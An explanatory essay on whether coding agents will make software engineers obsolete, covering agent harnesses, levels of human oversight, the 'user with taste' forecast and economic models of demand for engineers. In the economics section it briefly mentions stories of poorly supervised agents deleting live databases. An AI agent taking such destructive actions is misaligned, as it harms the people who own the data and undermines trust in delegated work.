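# Will Coding Agents Make Software Engineers Obsolete? The "User with Taste" Model of Software Work

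## What software engineers do, what coding agents do, and the "user with taste" proposal

Software engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining computer programs. For most of its history, people did all of this themselves, writing instructions, called code, in a language such as Python or Java. Since about 2025, they have handed more and more of the work to coding agents. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal, reads and edits files, runs code and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. At the leading AI companies, agents now write most of the code, and many developers no longer type code or read everything the agents produce.

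Some forecast that the engineer will become a "user with taste", someone who decides what to build and judges whether the result is good but does not look at how the program works inside. The phrase is a label for a family of related views, not one writer's proposal. Some people expect agents to take over even this role, while others think somebody will always have to understand the code. Which forecast is right depends largely on what engineers did before agents arrived, because typing code was only part of the job.

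### How software is made

An engineer or a product manager first finds out what users want and turns it into a specification, a description of what the program must do. The next step is to design the program, which means deciding how to divide it into parts and how those parts will exchange data. Then someone writes the code, along with tests, which are small programs that run the main one on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

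When a change is ready, its author submits a pull request, a set of code changes that needs approval before it joins the codebase (all the code behind the product). In code review, another engineer or an automated tool examines the changes. Approved changes go out to users in a release, a packaged version of the software. Engineers then maintain the program for as long as anyone uses it, fixing faults, adapting it to new laws and devices, and adding features the original designers hadn't planned. These stages rarely happen in strict order. A programmer halfway through the code often discovers that the specification left something out, and goes back to ask.

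The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the occupation similarly in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. It lists duties from analysing users' needs to documenting the system for whoever maintains it later. It says that writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility, and it treats "computer programmer", a person who writes, modifies and tests code, as a separate occupation, though in many software companies the same people do both jobs. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, lists 18 areas of knowledge in *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, the table of contents of its guide to the field. The first is requirements, meaning what the software has to do.

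In *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming*, Cooper revives an old division of software work into four roles. An analyst talks to the customer, a designer decides the overall structure, a programmer works out the algorithms and data structures, and a coder turns the programmer's plan into the exact syntax of a language. In the days of punched cards, large organisations gave the last two roles to different people. The two jobs merged after high-level languages arrived, because their compilers (translation programs) did much of the coder's work. Cooper thinks agents have now taken over the coder's role and that the other three still belong to people.

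### How a coding agent works

Every coding agent is built around a large language model, which is trained to continue a piece of text and can only produce text on its own. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, explains how a surrounding program, called the harness, enables the model to act.

Say an engineer types a request for a "like" button on a web page. The harness combines the request with a system prompt (standing instructions that can run to hundreds of lines) and a list of tools for tasks such as opening files and running commands. It sends all of this to the model. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, for example to open the file that draws the page. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model has no memory between calls. The cycle repeats when the model's next reply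 contains an edit, and again when a later one contains a request to run the tests.

The ability to run code matters most here. If a test fails, the error message is added to the conversation, and the model can use it in its next attempt. Many models also generate reasoning before they act, which helps them trace a fault through several files. Anthropic's guide to its agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together. *Loop engineering*, also from Anthropic, describes the simplest arrangement, in which the cycle stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. The person is then responsible for checking the button.

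A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) lists managing that limit among the harness's jobs. In a large codebase, the agent therefore works from the part it has opened and can miss a rule written elsewhere.

Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, counts three generations of AI coding tools. The first was autocomplete, which reached a wide audience in 2022 with GitHub Copilot. It suggested the next line as the engineer typed, and she accepted or ignored the suggestion. Next came agents that wrote code from a description while she watched and corrected them. Current agents can take a specification and work unsupervised for half an hour, several hours or, increasingly, days. They install what they need, look up solutions to errors and submit a pull request.

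The change took about four years. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched its Codex command-line agent that April, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (Russo, 2026), James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, recalls starting with Copilot's autocomplete, then moving to a chat-based agent around July 2024 and to Claude Code in late 2025. Around March 2026 he stopped approving each of the agent's actions by hand. By August he usually had five to ten sessions open at once.

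### Four levels of oversight

Several people have tried to rank these ways of working. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises Dan Shapiro's scale, which runs from "spicy autocomplete" to a "dark factory". *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reproduces two more, each with eight steps. These scales mostly track which tools people use and how many agents they run. A coarser scale is enough for asking what the person still knows about the program: she may write the code, read every change, check only tests and behaviour, or set only the direction.

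Suppose an engineer has to add refunds to a payment service that online shops use to charge customers' cards. Sometimes the bank issues a refund but its reply gets lost. If the payment service then sends the request again, the customer gets the money twice. Engineers usually prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each refund, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

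Suppose first that the engineer writes the code. To add refunds, she has to open the part of the program that handles charges, where she finds a colleague's note about lost replies, so she adds the reference. She sees every line she writes, the reasons for it, and much of the neighbouring code. She doesn't see the inside of the bank's system or any faults she doesn't know to look for. The same is true when she uses autocomplete, since she still follows each line as it appears.

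If an agent writes the feature and she reads every change, she gets a pull request of perhaps 400 lines. One of them resends the refund after ten seconds without a response, and she can check whether the reference stays the same on the second attempt. She does not see the designs the agent tried and dropped, or much of the code it left unchanged. That code may include a monthly sales report that counts every payment as final. The report would now be wrong, and no changed line refers to it. Russo works at this level. He writes no code by hand and often first sees the implementation in a pull request, but he reads it as he would a colleague's.

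An engineer who checks only the tests and the program's behaviour opens a trial version of the service. She refunds a $50 payment and sees $50 come back. She tries to refund $60 from the same payment, and the program refuses. The test report shows 38 passes and no failures. She doesn't read the code, so she doesn't see the line that resends the request. She and the agent will find the double refund before release only if one of them thinks of a test in which the bank's reply goes missing, and she is more likely to think of it if she has worked with banks before.

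Willison has moved some of his own work to this level. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he reports that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software that other people depend on. He compares this with managing a team that relies on another team's image-resizing service. You read the documentation, use the service, and look at its code only when something goes wrong. The comparison bothers him a little because Claude Code, unlike a team of people, has no reputation to lose.

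If the engineer only gives direction, she may contribute a single sentence, such as "Shops should be able to refund a customer without phoning us." Agents write the specification, the code and the tests, review one another's work and release the result. She sees the feature on the screen, as a shop owner would, and may track the number of complaints. She doesn't see the code, the tests or the agents' small decisions, which may include ending refunds after 90 days or letting any shop employee issue one. If the feature refunds a customer twice, she finds out when a shop's accounts don't balance.

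Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, from a "how loop", which produces the code, tests and other intermediate materials. People can stay in the how loop and inspect each line, or leave it entirely to the agents. Morris prefers a position he calls "on the loop", in which an engineer who is disappointed with the output changes the instructions and automatic checks that produced it, then has the agent redo the work. In the refund case, the engineer would add a standing rule that every request to a bank must survive a lost reply. She could do this while reading very little code, but she has to know enough to write the rule.

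Developers can give agents different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Osmani (2026), in *Earning taste and judgment*, advises giving agents more autonomy where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, and supervising them closely where failure would have serious consequences.

### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

"Vibe coding" and "agentic engineering" sound like points on the same scale, but the terms are also about responsibility. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 to mean telling a model what to make and forgetting that the code exists. Some people now use it for any programming with AI. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison argues for keeping the original sense, in which nobody has reviewed the code and it is prototype quality.

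People took longer to settle on a name for the professional counterpart. Willison (2025) proposed *Vibe engineering*, partly as a joke, for the work of experienced engineers who use AI heavily and stay accountable for the software. Karpathy suggested "agentic engineering" in early February 2026, and within weeks Willison noted that it was becoming the preferred term. In agentic engineering, agents do the work while a skilled person supervises and answers for the result.

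People disagree about how much of the code agentic engineering requires an engineer to read. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, says she must review every change and keep out any module she can't explain. Checking only how the software behaves would not meet that standard. A looser standard would include an engineer who doesn't read the code but has demanded a lost-reply test and will take responsibility if the refunds go wrong. A shop owner who asks an agent for a refund button, clicks it once and puts it online is vibe coding by any definition. Willison admits that vibe coding and agentic engineering have begun to blur in his own work.

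### What the "user with taste" would do

The closest recent statement of the forecast is Chris Paxton's *What Remains of Software Engineering* (2026), which divides solving an engineering problem into taste (determining what is good), judgement (deciding which problems are worth solving and how to formulate them) and execution. Paxton expects coding agents to take over execution completely. He says they need help with judgement and struggle with taste, and that both become more valuable as execution gets cheaper. In *From coder to curator*, André Staltz reaches a similar view from his side projects, where the AI builds and he curates.

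The proposal makes three claims. Agents will handle execution, which means designing and writing code once somebody has set the goal. People will keep direction-setting, which is choosing the problem and what counts as success, and outcome judgement, which is deciding from the program's behaviour whether it is good enough. And people will be able to do both well without reading the code. The third claim is the strongest, and it goes slightly further than Paxton himself does. He thinks that having a human look over every line is increasingly a waste of time, but he would still have someone read an agent's review of the change, and he considers how the system fits together to be one of the most important decisions.

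In this debate, "taste" means roughly the ability to tell good choices from bad ones where no test settles the matter. Writers apply it to two different things.

Product taste concerns what to build, such as whether a shop should be able to refund part of an order, or what the customer should read while the refund is on its way. Canatselis (2026) uses "taste" in this sense in *Taste Is the New Technical Skill*, where he complains that apps built in a weekend all have the same card layouts and gradient headers. He argues that their makers treated "can I build this?" and "should I build this?" as the same question.

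Technical taste concerns how to build software. An engineer can record a refund as a new entry beside the original payment, or overwrite the payment with a smaller amount. Both versions may look identical on the screen and pass the same tests, but overwriting the payment erases the history that an accountant will ask for next year. Osmani's *The Factory Model* describes this kind of taste as recognising when something looks correct but isn't, or when a solution does not fit the rest of the system. Cooper also treats taste as part of the programmer's role, used in choosing algorithms and data structures.

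The user with taste keeps product taste but gives up technical taste. That makes sense if agents develop enough technical taste themselves, or if technical taste stops mattering. Morris argues that it will still matter, because agents, too, work faster and get stuck less often in a well-structured codebase. He is responding to the argument that users care only about what they experience, so untidy code doesn't matter as long as an agent can still change it.

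The word "taste" caught on in early 2026. In February, OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote on X that "Taste is a new core skill." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Have good taste?*, collected similar remarks from the same month. Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, had written about taste as early as 2002. He now predicted that when anyone can make anything, people's choices about what to make will set them apart. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, agreed that knowing what to build had become the hard part. These remarks are about product taste, while essays by working engineers, such as Osmani's and Cooper's, are more often about technical taste. People who seem to agree that taste will matter may therefore have quite different jobs in mind.

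Some people disagreed from the start. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex already felt to him as if it had something like taste, and he saw no reason a model could not learn it. The investor Will Manidis objected to the ideal itself. The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes his complaint that it puts people at the end of the creative process, evaluating what a machine has already generated.

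### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Adam Tornhill, a programmer for more than 30 years, stopped writing code by hand in October 2025. In *Coding Is Dead (…But It Still Smells Funny)*, he asks whether software developers will still exist in a few years. The question could mean at least four things.

A task becomes obsolete when people stop doing it. Tornhill and Russo have already stopped typing code, though both still build software.

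A job title becomes obsolete when employers stop using it, though the work may well continue under another name. The separate job of coder disappeared this way, as its duties passed partly to compilers and partly to programmers. The title "software engineer" could also become obsolete if companies start advertising for "product builders" who do much the same work.

An occupation can also shrink. If one engineer with agents can add refunds as quickly as five engineers used to, the company might keep only one, or it might keep all five and build features it could never afford before. The task changes equally in both cases, but people lose their jobs only in the first.

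Finally, employers may stop paying extra for a skill, even one that engineers still use daily, because an agent supplies the same thing cheaply. Fowler quotes the researcher Annie Vella, who studied how 158 professional engineers use AI, on the fear that skills people spent years acquiring are "being commoditised". A skill can lose value this way even while employment grows, if companies hire more people for work that more people can do.

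The "user with taste" forecast predicts that the task of writing code will disappear and that the skill will lose most of its market value. It does not predict what the job will be called or how many people will have it.

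## Economic models: does cheaper code mean fewer engineers?

Whether a company uses coding agents to cut its engineering staff or to build more software depends on how much of the work still needs a person and how much more software customers buy as the price falls. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorted the leading views on AI and jobs by their assumptions. In its account, forecasts differ sharply partly because forecasters disagree about how well AI can substitute for workers and how quickly firms adapt.

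### The argument for obsolescence

The case that employers will stop paying for software engineers altogether needs four premises:

1. Agents match or outperform people at every stage of software work, from finding out what users want to maintaining the program years later.
2. A person working with an agent achieves no more than the agent alone.
3. The agent costs less than a person for the same work.
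4. No law, insurer or customer insists on a person.

If all four are true, an employer gains nothing by hiring an engineer. Otherwise, some work remains for people, though perhaps not much.

An agent as good as an engineer does not necessarily make her obsolete, because the two may make different mistakes. If she is adding refunds to the payment service, she and the agent together could catch a double refund that either would miss alone. She stops being useful only when she no longer catches any of the agent's mistakes, or when her corrections do as much harm as good.

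The premise about cost is also separate from ability. Under comparative advantage, a less capable worker can still find work while more capable ones are scarce. If a company could afford only ten agents, it might put them on its hardest designs and leave people to check the refund screens. But companies can buy more computing power, and comparative advantage guarantees a job but not a decent wage. If a review takes a person an hour and an agent can do it for $1, no employer will pay the person much more than $1 for that hour.

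Someone who holds the "user with taste" view accepts the first premise for execution but rejects it for setting direction and judging outcomes. The two forecasts therefore agree that agents will write the code, but disagree about whether agents will also take over the other two tasks.

### The forecasts and how they have fared

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations event held on 10 March, he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still specify what the app was for, make the overall design decisions and notice insecure designs. He thought AI would make programmers more productive while such tasks remained, but he expected that eventually "all those little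 islands will get picked off by AI systems", in software and in every other industry.

The first deadline fell between June and September 2025. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. The twelve-month prediction also came close at Anthropic, where Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code, according to Fortune (2026). Other companies moved more slowly. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), reports that Snap's chief executive put the figure at 65% of new code in April 2026. Amodei had not limited his forecast to AI companies and their customers, so although he was right about what the technology could do,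 he expected people to use it widely too soon.

He also complained to Patel that people had mistaken "90% of the code" for "90% of the engineers", and he laid out a scale between the two. Models first write 90% of the code, then all of it. Next they do 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, including testing features and writing memos, and then 100% of today's tasks. Even at that point, he said, engineers could move to new, higher-level work such as managing agents. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only further along the scale. He thinks this will happen but gave no date.

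He did give a date for the middle of the scale. At Davos in January 2026, he said that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, which would be between July 2026 and January 2027. *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that he hedged the forecast with "I think… I don't know…". Two months into that window, Anthropic said that Claude led more than a quarter of its research and development work and collaborated with staff on more than 90% of tasks, according to *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (AFP, 2026). Research and development is broader than software engineering, but leading a quarter of the work is far from doing most of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was also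 still hiring in October, though juniors made up a smaller share of its technical hires.

Amodei spent much of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years. By May 2026 his emphasis had changed. On stage with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which then expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offers two explanations, either that new evidence changed his mind or that the earlier warnings had become politically damaging. The statements can all be true if they describe different times. People may prosper on the remaining 10% until agents can do that too, as Amodei said in 2025 about the islands of work left to humans.

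### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining work will last. Their June 2026 essay divides software development into three layers: deciding (framing the problem, specifying the program and planning), executing (design and implementation) and delivering (testing, verification, integration, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result). To do any of the three well, engineers have to understand the codebase, the business and the environment where the software runs.

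On this account, agents have already compressed the middle layer but hardly changed the outer two, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how many engineers a company needs. Many developers never spent most of their time coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that reviewed earlier research and found estimates ranging from 9% to 61% of working hours, and its own data from 6,000 Microsoft developers were consistent with that range.

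Narayanan and Kapoor give different reasons why each outer layer will survive. Deciding is hard to automate because it draws on users' needs, market signals, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. They accept that agents will take over more and more decisions. But once every company can delegate a decision to an agent, doing so gives no company an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions that still distinguish their product. For example, once any shop platform can have an agent design a refund button, managers may compete over which customers to refund instantly and how to spot fraud. Because software keeps getting more complex, Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process.

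Narayanan and Kapoor's case for the delivery layer starts with reliability. They argue that today's agents make enough mistakes that a team releasing critical code without testing and understanding it would risk its own survival. That reason could disappear as agents improve, so they also argue that accountability is a choice societies make through professional norms, liability law and regulation. Legislators can require a person to answer for payment software even if an agent would do the job better alone. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, whose job is to keep the machine under control while it does the heavy lifting.

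Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the objection that companies won't pay for all this supervision. Stories of poorly supervised agents deleting live databases have been widely shared. They reply that these stories spread because they are unusual, and that other teams learn from them to be careful. They concede that settling the matter would require good data on how often people leave agents unsupervised in high-stakes work, which nobody has.

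The accountability argument defeats the fourth premise of the obsolescence case if societies choose to hold people accountable for software, as its proponents hope. It is weaker as a forecast of employment. A building site with cranes still needs crane operators, but it needs far fewer people to carry bricks. Similarly, a regulator could require someone to sign for each release of the payment service, and one engineer could sign for work that used to occupy twenty. How many releases she can responsibly sign for depends on how long she needs to understand each one. If she signs without understanding a release, she can be blamed when it fails, but her signature offers little protection against failure.

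The argument about deciding has a different gap. People can keep moving to harder decisions only while there are some that they make better than agents do, and if the first premise of the obsolescence case is true, there won't be any. The argument also gives no reason to think that the people making those decisions will be engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account also conflicts with the "user with taste" forecast. They say the person who delivers software must understand the system, and judging it from the outside would not be enough.

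### Brooks and the work that tools can't remove

Narayanan and Kapoor trace the idea that tools shrink only one part of the job to Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, written 40 years ago, when people already hoped that AI would make programmers far more productive. Brooks distinguished two sources of difficulty in software. Accidental complexity comes from the limits of current technology, such as a clumsy programming language, and better tools can reduce it. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, because specifying exactly how a program should behave is hard in any language.

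In the payment service, writing the code that sends a request to the bank is mostly accidental difficulty. An essential difficulty is deciding what should happen when the shop refunds a charge that the customer has already disputed with her bank. Someone has to make that decision even if writing the code becomes faster.

Brooks concluded that removing accidental complexity alone would not make programmers ten times as productive. If accidental complexity takes up half of the work, removing all of it doubles output. For a tenfold gain, it would have to take up nine-tenths of the work.

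Cao (2026), who works at an investment firm, rejects this limit in *Agentic Software*. Cao points out that the possible interactions between a program's parts grow much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs. People can keep only so many interactions in mind, while a model's capacity grows with the computing power used to train it, so Cao expects agents to handle essential complexity that people cannot. This is plausible when the difficulty is keeping track of many parts. It is less convincing for the disputed refund, where the bank, the shop and the customer want different things. An agent could propose a good compromise, but the company would still have to decide whose interests came first or let the agent choose. Cao also acknowledges that agents in one benchmark did far worse at continuous maintenance than at isolated tasks.

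### Why unlimited code may produce only a little more software

Brooks's arithmetic is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which Amodei has also cited. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If agents reduce coding time to nothing, a developer at the low end of the range, who used to spend 9% of her time coding, can get 1/0.91, or 1.10, times as much done. A developer at the high end, who spent 61%, can get 2.56 times as much done.

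Amdahl's law treats the other work as fixed for each piece of software. Economists use a more flexible formula, in which plentiful code can partly make up for scarce human effort:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is the amount of finished software, X is the amount of code, and H is the human effort that goes into deciding, checking and releasing. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on code. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily code can replace human effort. If s is large, a team with plenty of code can manage with little human effort, but if s is close to zero, extra code produces almost no additional finished software unless human effort increases too.

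Suppose that a = 0.5 and H = 1, and that s = 0.25, a value that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated from the records of GitHub developers. Then r = −0.75/0.25 = −3, and the formula becomes

Y = [0.5/X³ + 0.5]^(−1/3)

Before agents, X = 1 and Y = 1. If agents double the code, the bracket shrinks to 0.5625 and Y rises to 1.21. With eight times the code, the bracket is 0.501 and Y is 1.26. With unlimited code, the first term vanishes and Y is 0.5^(−1/3), which is also 1.26 to two decimal places. About 80% of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. After that, human effort limits output because the engineers have more code than they can use.

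These numbers are illustrative, and the ceiling is sensitive to them. When s is below 1, the ceiling equals (1 − a)^(1/r). Raising the weight on code from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts it from 1.26 to 2.15. Keeping the weight at 0.5 and raising s to 0.5 lifts it to 2, and raising s to 0.8 lifts it to 16. When s is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. A modest error in estimating s could therefore change the predicted gain from small to enormous.

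Real software passes through several stages, and Demirer and colleagues include them in their model. Lines of code go into files, files into pull requests, and so on up to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, so the gain shrinks each time. If the 1.26 from the example feeds a second stage with the same numbers, output there rises by a factor of only 1.10, and at a third stage by 1.05. A tool that speeds up a late stage, such as approving pull requests, therefore increases releases more than one that speeds up typing by the same factor.

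The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds H fixed. An engineer who no longer writes code can spend that time on checking. If she used to spend half her day deciding and checking and now spends all of it that way, H doubles, and the ceiling doubles to 2.52. Demirer and colleagues make the same simplification and note that real developers would reallocate their time.

A more serious limitation is that the ceiling exists only while people supply H. Demirer and colleagues include a number for how much agent output an hour of human review can cover. That number rises if agents make fewer mistakes, or if they summarise their changes so clearly that a reviewer can approve them in half the time. If agent output needs no review, that stage no longer requires a person. If agents supply all of H as well as X, doubling both doubles Y, and the ceiling disappears. The weak-link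 model shows what follows if human work remains necessary, but it gives no reason to think that it will.

Amodei's estimates to Patel are consistent with a bottleneck that is real but easing. In February 2026, when agents wrote nearly all the code at Anthropic, he guessed that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected it to keep rising as the company removed the remaining obstacles. Wilmers and colleagues later identified employees' attention as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

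### When cheaper software creates jobs

Higher productivity means each piece of software needs less labour, but employment can still grow if customers buy enough extra software. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that output per engineer rises by a factor A, that labour is the only cost, and that competition makes prices fall in step. The price drops to 1/A of its old level, and customers buy A^e times as much. Each unit now takes 1/A as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of A^e/A, or A^(e−1). With the gain of 1.26 from the weak-link example, employment rises by 12% if e is 1.5 and falls by 11% if e is 0.5. Larger gains in productivity magnify the effect in both directions:

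| Output per engineer | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times | −11% | no change | +12% |
| 2.52 times | −37% | no change | +59% |
| 10 times | −68% | no change | +216% |

Under these assumptions, engineers receive all the money customers spend on software, so employment grows only if total spending grows. Suppose the price of a website for a dental practice falls from $20,000 to $2,000. A dentist who would have paid the old price now spends $18,000 less. To make up the difference, nine dentists who previously went without a website must each buy one at the new price.

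Real markets depart from these assumptions. Part of the money will go to whoever runs the agents. And if a company keeps the savings as profit instead of lowering its prices, customers have no reason to buy more, so a 1.26-fold gain in productivity lets it produce the same software with 21% fewer engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic, and the history of programming supports them. The United States had almost no programming jobs around 1950 and has millions today, while the amount of software has grown about a millionfold. They contrast this with farming, where machines displaced most workers because people can eat only so much. The publisher Tim O'Reilly points out that assembly language, compilers, Windows and web frameworks each made some programming skill unnecessary, and each time the number of programmers grew. He argues that if AI makes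 programmers ten times as productive and the opportunities for useful software multiply by twenty, the world will need twice as many programmers. In the formula, that corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.3.

O'Reilly's figure of twenty is a supposition, though, and demand probably differs between markets. Consumer apps compete for people's limited time. Business demand for software has more room to grow, because many business processes still run without it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers already work in-house at companies outside the software industry, and they think that share may increase.

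People often call this hopeful outcome Jevons's paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that as steam engines used coal more efficiently, total coal consumption rose. Engineers' time is like the coal, so if each hour produces more software, customers may want more hours in total. But the improved engines still burned coal, and an engine that ran on something else would have reduced coal consumption however popular it became. If agents no longer need an engineer's time, a boom in software will increase demand for computing power but not for engineers. The historical record has the same limitation, because every earlier tool still left people with the work of deciding and delivering.

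Even if demand does eventually respond, an engineer who loses her job in 2027 won't benefit much if the boom comes in the 2040s. Customers have to notice what they can now afford, and workers have to retrain. In his May remarks, Amodei also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a big disruption. O'Reilly cites the economic historian James Bessen, who studied the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, in the early 1800s. Wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution, partly because owners kept the gains and partly because workers and inventors needed decades to learn to use the machines well.

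### Voss's forecast: agents take the whole lifecycle

Laurie Voss, who co-founded the company behind npm, a widely used registry of JavaScript code, is as hopeful about demand as Narayanan and Kapoor but expects agents to take over much more of the work. Voss's ten-year forecast in *We are all Product Engineers now*, published as Seldo (2026), assumes that agents will take over the entire software development lifecycle and that there is no upper limit to how much software people need.

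Voss ranks software tasks by how soon agents will take them over. The cost of writing code has already collapsed. Reviewing and maintaining code come next, followed by releasing software and scaling it to more users. Agents were still mediocre at most of this in September 2026, but Voss sees nothing structural to stop them from improving. Voss calls three tasks "possibly safe": deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software delightful to use. Voss is least sure about the last. The remaining job is product engineering, which is close to the role of the "user with taste".

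Voss disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about delivery. They expect people to keep verifying software and taking responsibility for it, partly because society can insist on it. Voss treats verification as another skill that agents haven't yet learned. If Voss is right, most of H in the weak-link formula disappears, productivity rises much further, and the outcome moves towards the bottom row of the table. The profession then triples or loses two-thirds of its members, depending on demand. Voss acknowledges how much this matters, saying that anyone who rejects the assumption of unlimited demand probably thinks software developers are doomed.

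The evidence for that assumption is suggestive. Voss argues that dentists, schools and government departments have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones, and that small businesses run on a spreadsheet, a group chat and someone's memory. Voss adds that developers would not earn so much unless demand were practically infinite. High pay shows that developers are scarce at today's prices, but not how much more software people would buy at a tenth of the price. Employment could also fall even if demand kept growing forever. If every halving of the price led customers to buy 30% more software, the amount of software would grow without limit, but total spending on it would fall each time, and so would the number of engineers.

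### Could domain experts do the job instead?

Even if the amount of software grows and human effort remains essential to making it, engineers could still lose out if lawyers, nurses and accountants build their own tools. A law firm's lawyers understand its needs best, so if an agent can write the code for them, they might not need an engineer.

Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to bet against this forecast. People made similar predictions about FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but almost anyone can learn a language's syntax, and the barrier in each case turned out to be skilled judgement and accountability. They think the forecast confuses vibe coding with agentic engineering. O'Reilly makes a related point with Addy Osmani's "70% problem", in which people who can't program get an impressive demo from AI and then get stuck on the last 30% because they don't know enough to find the faults or guide the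 AI to a solution. That observation is weaker evidence now, because it predates the current agents, which find and fix many faults on their own.

People who aren't programmers have been building their own software tools for decades, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that such democratisation never happened. Accountants, for example, build elaborate spreadsheets without calling themselves programmers. As non-programmers took over the simple work, the profession grew by taking on more complex work. O'Reilly describes how WordPress let people make websites without writing code, while successful sites became so complex that they needed more professional programmers than before.

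People's willingness to build their own software also matters. Drawing on a conversation with Voss, Bronsdon (2026) argues in *Software Engineering is Dead. Long Live Product Engineering* that most people don't want to design and maintain software and would like an app that works. Voss expects a revival of the systems analyst, who in the 1960s worked out what an organisation needed before anyone wrote a program. This is the analyst in Cooper's four roles. A dentist could describe her booking system to an agent herself, but she may prefer to see patients and pay someone who has done it for fifty other practices.

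The case for engineers depends on which tasks remain. If people still have to deliver software, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they will need knowledge that engineers have and most users lack. A lawyer who builds a tool for searching contracts will spot a misread clause sooner than an engineer would, but she may not think to ask whether one client can see another's documents, or what happens to the files if the power fails during a backup. If agents handle all of that reliably, as Voss expects, people will only need to know what users want and recognise when they have got it. In a law firm, the lawyer is already better at both. The "user with taste" could then be almost anyone who knows the field, and former engineers would have to compete for the role on their experience of turning other people's vague wishes into products.

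## What engineers learn by writing and reading code, and whether it can be lost

The "user with taste" judges programs whose code she has never read. Jared Palmer argues in *Code you didn't write* that taste now matters most before any code exists, in knowing what to ask for. Palmer is an engineering executive at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Critics of this view think engineers learned what to ask for by writing, reading and repairing code. If they are right, an engineer who gives up that work will slowly lose her taste, and a beginner who never does it won't develop any.

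Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe in the *Journal of Expertise* the rise of an "AI orchestrator", an expert who judges the quality of work she may be unable to do herself and remains responsible for it. They warn that the role may not last, because AI so far appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to develop this judgement.

### How a refund goes out twice

Suppose an agent has added refunds to the payment service, and its code resends a request if the bank doesn't reply within ten seconds. The code gives the second attempt a new reference instead of reusing the original one, so the bank treats it as a separate refund.

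A shop refunds a customer $50. The bank pays the customer, but its reply gets lost. Ten seconds later the program tries again, the bank pays another $50, and this time the reply arrives. The shop's screen and the service's own records both show a single $50 refund, but the customer has received $100.

All 38 tests pass. They use a small program that stands in for the bank and always replies. One test covers the second attempt by having the stand-in refuse the first request and accept the next. Trying again is right in that case, because no money moves when a bank refuses a request. No test covers the case where the bank makes the payment but doesn't reply.

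Trying the feature by hand won't help much either. If one reply in 10,000 goes missing, an engineer who makes 100 trial refunds has about a 1% chance of triggering the fault, and would have to read the bank statement to notice it. She would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of triggering it. A service that handles 10,000 refunds a day would overpay about one customer a day.

Once an engineer who knows banks has asked about lost replies, an agent can write the missing test and repair the code in minutes.

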